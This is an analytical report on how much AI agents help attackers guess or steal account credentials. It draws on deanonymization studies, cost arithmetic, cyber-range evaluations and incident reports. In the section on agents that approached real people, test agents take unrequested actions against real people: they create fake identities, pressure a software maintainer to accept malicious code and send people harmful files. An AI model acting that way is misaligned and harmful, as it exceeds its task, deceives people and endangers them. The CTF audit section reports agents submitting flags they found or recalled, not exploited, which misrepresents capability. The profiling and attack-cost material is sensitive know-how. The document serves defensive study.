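The closest real test is still the 2013 Facebook experiment, in which public profiles helped a guessing program only slightly. An agent would find more facts than the researchers did, but these would help only if people use them in their credentials. Repeating the experiment with a current agent and consenting volunteers would answer the question better than another count of collected facts.

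### How often agents identify the wrong person

In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that demonstrations of such tools had "substantially outpaced" evaluation. More than 20 of the studies named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. That study found a rate of 4%, under conditions that the reviewers call favorable and impossible to reproduce. They found no shared benchmark and little work on verifying results.

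The review also gives an example of how much results depend on the test. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. But when other researchers had models do an analyst's work, from sorting raw reports to writing a report on an attacker, none met the analysts' standard on the hardest parts.

Studies of pseudonymous accounts are an exception, because the researchers often know the right answer and can count mistakes. Their results matter for password guessing because a pseudonymous account can reveal usernames and personal details that its owner keeps off professional pages.

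Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent with web access on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they asked the agent to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52%, and 10% to 28% of the names it gave were wrong.

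An attacker who already has a named target needs to search in the other direction, from the person to their accounts. The researchers built a separate system for this, which started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that only 1% of its matches were wrong, it found 45% of the accounts. A method adapted from earlier research found 0.1%.

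Both tests probably overestimate how exposed most people are. The users had once linked their accounts publicly, so they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person, and asked agents to name that person. The best agents succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. For the six strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of all the names suggested were correct. Of the names that an agent marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker could also keep only the high-confidence names, without knowing the answers, but would lose some correct matches.

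Success varied greatly with occupation. Averaged over all the set-ups, agents confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their credits with large casts. All 822 people had chosen to describe themselves online, so Wen and Li warn against applying these rates to the general population. The study also suggests that models are improving rapidly. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

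Agents don't always beat purpose-built software. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents a few of a person's film ratings, slightly altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for a purpose-built method from 2008. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

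In a second test, an agent with web access studied 40 anonymous search histories that researchers had chosen because they contained many clues. The researchers could confirm ten of the identities the agent proposed, but they didn't have the correct answers for the others, so the test doesn't provide an error rate.

### What a wrong match costs the attacker

If an agent matches an account to the wrong person, the attacker wastes the money spent on research and some of the limited guesses the login page allows. Guesses based on a stranger's birthday will almost always fail, and they replace popular passwords that might have worked, so the attacker could do worse than with no personal data. But the loss is small if the research is cheap, because the attacker can move on to someone else once the login page rejects the guesses.

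In the Hacker News test, 338 attempts produced 226 correct names, so each correct name cost 338 / 226 ≈ 1.5 times as much as an attempt, or about $1.50 to $6. This assumes that every target can be found. Many people have no pseudonymous account, and for them any match is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect:

share of matches that are right = π × t / (π × t + π × m + (1 − π) × f).

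Here π is the share of targets who have an account to find. Of those targets, the system matches a share t to the right account and a share m to a wrong one. Of the targets with no account to find, it matches a share f to someone else's account.

In the Hacker News test, t was about 0.67, m was about 0.07 and every target had an account to find, which gives the 90% above. If only one target in ten had an account to find, and the system named someone for 10% of the others, 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.007 + 0.09) ≈ 41% of its matches would be right.

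An attacker can limit these errors by ignoring uncertain matches. In a test on Reddit users, researchers estimated that a strict system could find about 9% of the people who had a match, with 90% of its answers correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. But it would have to process a very large number of people to find each match, which would make each one expensive.

An agent can also mix sources about the right person with unrelated ones. A varied group of volunteers checked the results of Chen and colleagues' agent and confirmed 92% of the facts, but only 70% of the web addresses it gave as sources. An attacker who wanted to verify a birthday would often have to look elsewhere, so the agent would save less work.

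### How many people become worth attacking

Cheaper research makes less valuable accounts worth attacking. In the earlier example of 300 takeovers, the attacker has usable data on half of the targets, guesses the password for 20% of those, and gets in with 30% of the correct passwords. Researching one person then produces 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 takeovers on average, so the research pays only if

value of the account > cost of researching one person / 0.03.

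The table applies this to the published costs. The human cost assumes a wage of $20 an hour for the 18 minutes the experts needed.

| Who or what does the research | Cost per person | Account value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $6.08 | $203 |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | up to $3 | up to $100 |
| System of Casoria and Romano | $0.16 | $5.33 |
| Search agent of Kim and colleagues | $0.022 | $0.73 |

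The last row is the least realistic because that agent collected work contact details, which would rarely count as usable data. The 16-cent profile is a better guide to what research might cost. The 23andMe hacker asked for much more, $1 to $10 a person, for stolen data that included birth years, although stolen records are probably more reliable.

By these figures, switching from a human expert to the 16-cent system would make it profitable to research any account worth between about $5 and $203. The number of additional people put at risk would depend on how many accounts fall in that range, which none of these studies measured.

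The people who become worth attacking may publish less about themselves than the earlier targets did, which would make the real increase smaller. If the attacker had usable data on only 10% of them instead of half, the break-even value for the 16-cent system would rise from $5.33 to $26.67.

Research is only one of the attacker's costs. Suppose making the login attempts and turning a stolen account into money cost another $1 per target. Replacing the human expert with an agent would then cut the total from $7.08 to $1.16, a factor of six, while the cost of research alone would fall by a factor of 38. Once research costs a few cents per target, reducing that cost further hardly changes who is worth attacking.

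The calculation also counts every takeover as a result of the research. An attacker would have gotten into some of those accounts without knowing anything about the owner, by trying popular passwords or ones that had already leaked. Paying for an agent makes sense only for the additional accounts that the attacker needs personal data to take over.

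## Do agents get into accounts in security tests?

Agents now reliably break into simulated company networks in security tests, some of which require them to steal passwords. But no published test appears to have an agent start with public facts about a real person and try to log in to that person's account. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a personalized credential attack would work, though they are good evidence of how quickly agents are improving at hacking.

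### What the tests measure

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. In other tests, it has to find or exploit flaws in real software. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the agent has to chain many steps together.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, criticized evaluations of these capabilities as ad hoc and lacking systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. The early phases matter most for a personalized attack, because that is when the attacker finds facts about someone and uses them to get a working login. Most tests skip these phases because a simulated network has no real people in it.

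A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent did what the test was meant to measure. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the set of challenges, came with evidence of a real exploit. In other cases, agents read an exposed flag, worked it out by reasoning or, occasionally, reproduced it from their training data.

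Milner and colleagues cite a study in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, but several of its answers came from published solutions. A password test would have the same problem. An agent with web access that submits the right password may have guessed it from a birthday or found it in an old leak. Either would open the account, but finding a leaked password wouldn't show that agents guess well.

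### A simulated company network

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reports the test closest to password guessing. The agent attacked a network that security professionals use for practice. The network has five servers and software that imitates staff activity, and it runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. The agent started inside the network, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. OpenAI's o1 model planned the attack, and its GPT-4o model carried it out.

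The agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs. It took over three accounts in two of the runs, two in another and one in each of the other three. These 11 takeovers involved only five different accounts, because the agent took over some accounts in more than one run.

Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account, calculated by averaging the separate figures from six runs. The total bill of about $139 works out to $12.63 for each of the 11 takeovers, or about $28 for each of the five different accounts. All three figures are low compared with the $100 to $300 an hour that security firms charge for a human tester.

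The accounts belonged to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The agent noticed this from the usernames and suggested matching passwords, including phrases associated with a particular character. Happe and Cito thought this especially valuable, and professional testers they spoke to agreed. This is a small example of the personalization that Carlini and colleagues predicted, but Happe and Cito don't report that any of the themed guesses opened an account. The successes they describe include a password stored in a readable file and another that the agent recovered offline with the RockYou list.

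The agent also missed a more personal clue in a file on the network, a message between two of the characters that mentioned an object by name. The agent recognized both characters but didn't connect them to their accounts or consider the object's name as a password. It could follow an obvious theme but failed when it had to link a fact to a particular person.

The agent was also bad at running specialist software. About 36% of its commands were invalid, and 94% of its attempts to use one standard cracking program failed, mostly because it supplied data in the wrong format. Newer models probably make far fewer of these mistakes, but in early 2025 an agent could not reliably run a guessing program as well as a person.

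The test overstates the danger to real people mainly because the network's designers planted weaknesses for students to find. A real person's password may not be on a famous list or in a file that a stranger can read. Happe and Cito also gave the agent a list of usernames to stand in for research in public sources, so the agent didn't have to find its targets. A model's training data also contains far more about the characters of a popular series than about an ordinary employee.

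Counting runs with at least one success also produces a much higher number than the success rate for a given person. If an attacker tries to get into n accounts and has the same independent chance p with each, the chance of opening at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

As noted earlier, trying a site's most popular password opened nearly 1% of accounts. In a company with 300 employees and the same habits, one such guess per account would have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95% chance of opening at least one account. Any particular employee's account would have only a 1% chance of being opened. The company has reason to worry about the 95%, but the success of a personalized attack is measured by the chance of opening a particular person's account.

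Other features of the test limited the agent. The test ended after two hours, with an average of 6.5 promising leads still open, and used models from 2024. The instructions also prohibited repeated login guesses on any one account.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

Newer models have done much better on harder networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a test network called The Last Ones, in which the agent has to steal data from a company's protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps include stealing credentials, exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines. The accounts are simulated, and the agent steals their credentials instead of working out what a person would have chosen.

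In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared models released over 18 months, giving each the same limit on how much text it could process. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Later models began to finish the whole attack.

| Model | Range | Completed | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
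| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

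AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April figure, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May figures. With ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six could be luck. The December result is much more certain, since a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

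Zero Energy also partly answers the objection to planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so the public shouldn't expect the same results from the released model.

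These tests are weak evidence about whether agents can take over a person's account. AISI describes The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as undefended networks "where initial access has already been gained", and says agents there are not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team to respond, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, although they had no login credentials.

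Zero Energy also had no real users and no internet connection, so an agent there couldn't look anyone up, exploit human habits or deceive anybody. Someone attacking a stranger's email account starts outside, at the login page. AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that start with a foothold, which would at least show how much of the success depended on the foothold.

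The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models both with and without a stolen employee credential. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos, given one such credential, took administrator control of the network on every attempt. It was also the only model in the comparison to get in from outside without a credential. A working login therefore still seems to help an attacker with a weaker model a lot. The order of the models may have changed, because Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) now has an addendum with revised rankings. The test supplied the stolen credential, so it measured how much a password helps an agent but not whether the agent could have guessed it.

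Better network hacking could still affect personal accounts indirectly. Suppose an agent spent $168 breaking into a company and stole the logins of 100,000 customers. Each login would have cost less than a fifth of a cent, though the attacker might still have to recover the passwords from hashes. This would raise a, the share of people for whom an attacker has usable data, because more people would have a known sister password. The attacker could then use ordinary stuffing software to try the stolen logins on other sites.

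### Agents that approached real people

One AISI test accidentally reached real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which the agents had open internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them to run harmful programs. AISI found no resulting harm.

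The incident shows that an agent can pick out relevant people, research them and write to them without a human directing each step. Earlier tests of profiling, which cost cents to dollars per person, had not shown agents acting on what they found. The incident does not show whether the approach would often work, because the agents contacted few people and the maintainer they pressed hardest has a job that includes rejecting suspicious code. None of the behaviors that AISI highlighted involved guessing a person's password.

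Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. These numbers can't serve as a general rate of such behavior. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The controls are sensible, but they make it harder to test whether an agent can use public information about someone to log in to their account, because the agent needs the internet to find that information.

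### System cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. The most prominent hacking tests in late-2026 cards concern software flaws. For example, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights four evaluations, including one based on the Firefox browser and one on open-source programs, but none on password guessing.

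Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests by outside partners, in which credentials were again part of a network. One used private ranges whose planted weaknesses included reused credentials, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's chapter on hacking. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges. Planting a reused password guarantees that reuse will work somewhere in the range, whereas leaked passwords opened only about 7% of the Google accounts in the study by Thomas and colleagues.

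Outside assessments have a similar focus. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest category.

The companies' risk thresholds partly explain this emphasis. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra places the model in the company's highest category of hacking risk. Thesis9 reports that one criterion for this category is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Breaking into ordinary people's accounts with old passwords would not meet that criterion, however many accounts an agent got into. A company that tests mainly for the most severe attacks could therefore miss a large rise in account break-ins like these.

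### The missing experiment

A direct test would need volunteers who agree to let researchers attack their own passwords. Two attackers would target each volunteer, one with the best conventional tools and the other with the same tools plus an agent. Both would get the same starting information, such as a name and an email address, and the same time, money and number of guesses. They would submit their guesses to a trusted third party instead of trying to log in, and the third party would report only whether each attacker had guessed the real password. The volunteers would then change their passwords.

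The difference between the two success rates would show how much the agent adds, but not whether the gain came from better research or better guessing. Testing four combinations would separate the two:

| | Conventional program ranks the guesses | Language model ranks the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Person collects the data** | Baseline | Effect of better guessing |
| **Agent collects the data** | Effect of better research | Combined effect |

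The researchers would also have to record the source of each correct guess. If the agent's extra successes were mostly exact copies of leaked passwords, the agent would have improved the search for leaks, not the guessing.

Such a study would need more people than the volunteer studies so far, which had between 14 and 100. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

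n ≈ 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the success rates without and with the agent. Detecting a rise from 20% to 26% would take about 770 people per group. Having both attackers target the same people would reduce this considerably. If the agent found 8% of passwords that the other attacker missed, and missed 2% that the other found, about 215 volunteers would be enough.

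The closest existing model for a password study is research with human participants by the policy institute RAND. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that most novices and most technically skilled participants failed the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. RAND reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of these challenges with agents, but warns that such tests leave out whatever AI does for defenders. A password study could use real passwords in place of the challenges.

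Volunteers might improve their passwords before the test. The agent would also find facts about volunteers' relatives who had not agreed to take part. After the July incident, researchers would have good reason to let the agent read web pages but not send messages or create accounts.

Even then, the experiment would not measure how often a correct password opens an account, because that would require the cooperation of a company that runs a login page. Google, which has already tested leaked passwords on its own accounts, could run a similar trial on accounts that volunteers set aside for it.

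## What reported attacks show

Public reports on AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe criminals who tried common passwords, stole credentials or exploited software flaws. In the main cases, no language model worked out someone's password from facts about that person. But agents let one person or a small group attack far more targets and sort through far more stolen data than they could have by hand.

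### Common passwords on 600 firewalls

The case closest to password guessing involved firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of an organization's network. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, according to AWS. The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls with an exposed administration page, then tried "commonly reused credentials" on logins that required no second factor. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls.

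"Commonly reused" could mean passwords leaked from the victims or passwords that many organizations use. AWS advises owners to change "default and common" credentials, which suggests the second meaning. If so, this was password spraying. The attacker doesn't seem to have adapted the guesses to each victim. AWS describes the choice of targets as opportunistic, with no focus on any one industry.

Most of the damage after that came from password theft and reuse. The firewalls' configuration files stored remote users' passwords in a form the attacker could recover, so one weak administrator password could expose many stronger ones. The attacker used the stolen passwords to enter internal networks and, at several organizations, copied the entire database of account credentials. At least one victim's most powerful administrator account had a password that was either weak or the same as one stored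 on the firewall.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write software and generate commands. They once gave a model a complete map of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. AWS says the amount and variety of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced team, but that one person or a very small group produced all of it. They still failed at almost anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and couldn't adapt a plan when it didn't match what they found.

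The campaign is evidence of a larger N in N × a × g × d, but not of a higher g, because a conventional script trying the same common passwords would have opened the same firewalls. The lack of a second authentication factor made d close to 1. AWS believes an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole but less so for the logins, because attackers automated password spraying long before language models could help. The AI probably contributed more after the attacker had logged in.

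AWS knows this much because the attacker left attack plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a public server. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so the attackers in the best-documented cases may be less skilled than most.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an operation from the second quarter of 2026 that Google investigated. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to set up a group of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials, fixing their own errors and switching network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's systems.

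The agents stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours, including some that belonged to third parties rather than the organization whose systems the attacker had taken over. None of the published accounts describes the agents guessing passwords or tailoring the attack to individuals. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the techniques familiar and thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more.

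Published accounts disagree about who was responsible for the operation. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malware in open-source software. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) treat TeamPCP's activities as separate from it.

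Google also found an exposed server running an agent-based system that could organize and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Checking helps because many stolen credentials no longer work, as Google found when it tested leaked passwords on its own accounts. An agent that quickly finds the working ones saves the attacker labor and may get into accounts before their owners change the credentials, but it doesn't raise the chance that a credential was correct when stolen.

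When Google published these cases in September, it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Within ten weeks, it had found an operation that it believes AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Whenever a software maker published a fix, the agents compared the old and new code, inferred the flaw, then wrote and carried out an attack. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

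This is good evidence that criminals can have agents carry out a whole attack on real systems without help. But the agents got in through software flaws, where password strength makes no difference. Investigators also found password-guessing scripts, but Otto doesn't say whose passwords they were meant to guess or whether any guesses succeeded, and such scripts predate language models.

If agents make software flaws much easier to exploit, attackers may have less reason to guess passwords. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Software flaws were already a more common starting point for breaches than credential abuse.

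### Credentials that belong to software

Many of the credentials in these cases were keys and tokens, which programs use to identify themselves to other programs, rather than people's passwords. They are usually long random strings, so knowing someone's birthday or old password doesn't help an attacker guess them. The attacker has to find them, and developers sometimes leave them in published code by mistake. Both agents and ordinary software can search for them at great scale.

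The clearest example is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models since December 2025. The report describes several criminals probably affiliated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys. A parallel operation gathered access tokens from software developers. These keys and tokens gave initial access in most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person.

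Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. In a separate breach, an attacker used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Tokens like these can let an attacker in without a password, and sometimes without a second factor.

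Criminals also steal keys to AI services, which they can resell or use to run their agents at someone else's expense. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Attackers can use other software keys to rent computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed token to rent high-performance processors and left the victim with the bill.

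The 23,800 secrets on the server that Google found included credentials for cloud and AI services, but the published figures don't separate these from personal passwords. A headline about thousands of stolen credentials may therefore describe very few people's accounts. Counting all 23,800 as evidence about password attacks would exaggerate how much agents have changed those attacks.

A software key that opens a company's customer database could still expose the passwords or hashes stored there. Anthropic also lists offline cracking among the ways the affiliates processed the stolen data, so they probably did some password guessing. Anthropic gives no results for the cracking and doesn't say that Claude made the guesses more accurate.

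### Attackers who studied individuals

Several attackers used AI to research particular people, but for purposes other than guessing passwords. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to profile victims from infostealer data. Such data often already includes the victims' passwords, so the criminal doesn't need to guess them. A profile could help the criminal decide which victims were worth robbing. In the earlier threshold, g × d × v > c, it would help find accounts with a high value, v, without changing g.

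The most personalized operation in Anthropic's 2026 report was Russian espionage against governments, embassies and defense companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spies used AI to collect information from public sources and build lists of people to attack. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They could pick out people connected to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers, by combining hotel guest records with data stolen from guests' devices.

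The spies had done much of the research that targeted guessing requires, but they stole access instead. They used malware that copied passwords saved in browsers, and phishing that tricked people into approving a login through a genuine sign-in process. They took email from at least eight organizations this way. Stealing access was probably the better choice because it works even against a random password. The best conventional guessing programs fail to guess most passwords within 100 tries.

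State groups from other countries have used AI in similar ways. SecurityWeek reports that a Chinese group used language models to profile high-value targets, and an Iranian group used them to find people's email addresses and research those people in public sources. Both groups used AI to write messages meant to convince the recipients. This is evidence that attackers value cheap personal research, as Carlini and colleagues predicted, but they are using it to deceive people.

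The most worrying case for targeted guessing involves a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone with Claude, the activist built a search engine for personal data and loaded it with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and new break-ins. The system could match records from different leaks and put phone numbers and national identity numbers into a standard format. Visitors to the resulting sites could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement.

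The same kind of database could supply a guessing program with facts, and with sister passwords if any of the leaks contained passwords. It would raise a for everyone in it at almost no cost per person, while an agent that researches people one at a time would cost far more. The activist apparently built it to expose people, not to log in to their accounts. Collecting data on this scale also didn't require AI. Criminals had put 1.4 billion leaked logins in a single file years earlier, though matching many different kinds of records takes more programming.

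The public cases are fairly good evidence that credential theft is common, but only weak evidence that AI-assisted guessing is rare. None of them shows attackers using a person's profile to guess that person's password. Attackers may have found guessing less profitable than theft, but a good guess also leaves little evidence. When a visitor enters the right password on the third try, the site can't distinguish a guess from a bought password or an owner who mistyped it twice. The companies that sell access to larger models also wouldn't see an attacker running a model such as PassLLM on a private computer.

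### Misleading labels on login traffic

Websites can't reliably tell how many of their visitors are AI agents, because software can identify itself as almost anything. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from an analysis by the security company Cequence. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. The visits were part of a credential stuffing attack. They all went to the sign-in page and returned an error.

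The false visits outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two. Someone who counted both as genuine would have put agent traffic at two and a half times its real level and concluded that agents were trying stolen passwords in bulk, but nothing in the published account suggests that the attackers used a language model.

The lack of any successful login is weak evidence of how many stolen passwords were right. If each of the 414,210 visits had tried a different customer's leaked password, and those passwords had worked as often as in the Google study (6.9%), about 28,600 would have been correct. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 414 logins. The site may have rejected the visits before checking the passwords, or most of the stolen usernames may have had no account there.

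It is just as easy to mistake legitimate agent traffic for an attack. In September, a large telecom company began receiving traffic from a newly launched personal AI agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, presumably for customers who had asked it to. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of its actions as automated but not malicious.

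A browser update revealed the agent. The company's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% within 48 hours, as if a single operator had updated all the browsers at once. Such clues help identify automated traffic, but they don't show whether it comes from a script or an agent, or whether an agent is working for a customer or a criminal.

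At a third company, Cequence's system blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days. Conventional bot detection would have missed about 82% of that traffic. Cequence has a commercial interest in showing that older tools fail, but all three examples support its advice to judge visitors by their behavior rather than by how they identify themselves. They also mean that a rise in visits labeled as AI is poor evidence that AI attacks are rising, and a low count doesn't prove they are rare.

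### Faster and cheaper, but familiar

National agencies have a broader view of attacks than a single company does. On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the agency said AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had cut their costs, largely because they can combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security testers originally designed these frameworks to find weaknesses with the owner's permission. The agency also said the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability.

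Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned in a speech of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents that was still to come. He said the danger lay in old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale, not in new ways to attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were discovering. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, had likewise reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of fixes.

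These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply from a low level while attacks in general grew much less than the number of known flaws. Victims' reports also take time to reach the authorities, so an increase that began in September might not have been clear until November. The published accounts of the agency's warning don't include the number of attacks or a breakdown by method, so the rise can't be attributed to password attacks.

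Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion from its own cases. None depended on an entirely new technique, and the methods included stolen credentials, phishing and attacks on software the victims had not updated. Attackers still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic also notes that more autonomous attacks aren't always more harmful, since people directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

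Anthropic expects autonomy to reduce an attacker's costs while leaving the potential rewards largely unchanged, which would make less valuable targets worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues made a similar argument. But Anthropic thinks autonomy will encourage operations that attack more targets with less involvement in each. The firewall campaign fits that description, since the attacker tried many organizations and abandoned the difficult ones.

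### What the reports leave out

Incident reports are more useful for establishing that an attack happened than for measuring how often attacks succeed, because they usually give the number of successes but not the number of attempts. The table shows what was counted in each of the main cases and which figure is missing.

| Case | Published figure | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall campaign | More than 600 devices entered | Number of devices the attacker tried |
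| Six-hour operation | Thousands of credentials compromised | Number of systems the agents attacked |
| Server found by Google | More than 23,800 secrets stored | Number that still worked |
| Marketplace attack | 414,210 visits, all with errors | Number of accounts tried and passwords that were correct |
| French-speaking activist | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | Number a similar attacker would have entered without AI |

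The missing figures could completely change the interpretation. The firewall attacker's success rate was about 10% if they tried 6,000 devices, but 0.1% if they tried 600,000, in which case the campaign succeeded only because each attempt took so little effort. In the activist's case, the total is known and the success rate was about 33%. But those targets were organizations, and the main way in was a software flaw that let the attacker create an administrator account without valid credentials, so the rate doesn't measure the chance of guessing a person's password.

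None of the reports includes a comparable attacker who worked without AI. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, none of which is a success rate. Scale corresponds most closely to N. Completing a theft in three hours instead of three days could improve the odds of success, but only if it lets the attacker finish before anyone responds. To estimate AI's effect on any of the three, investigators have to judge what the attacker could have done without it.

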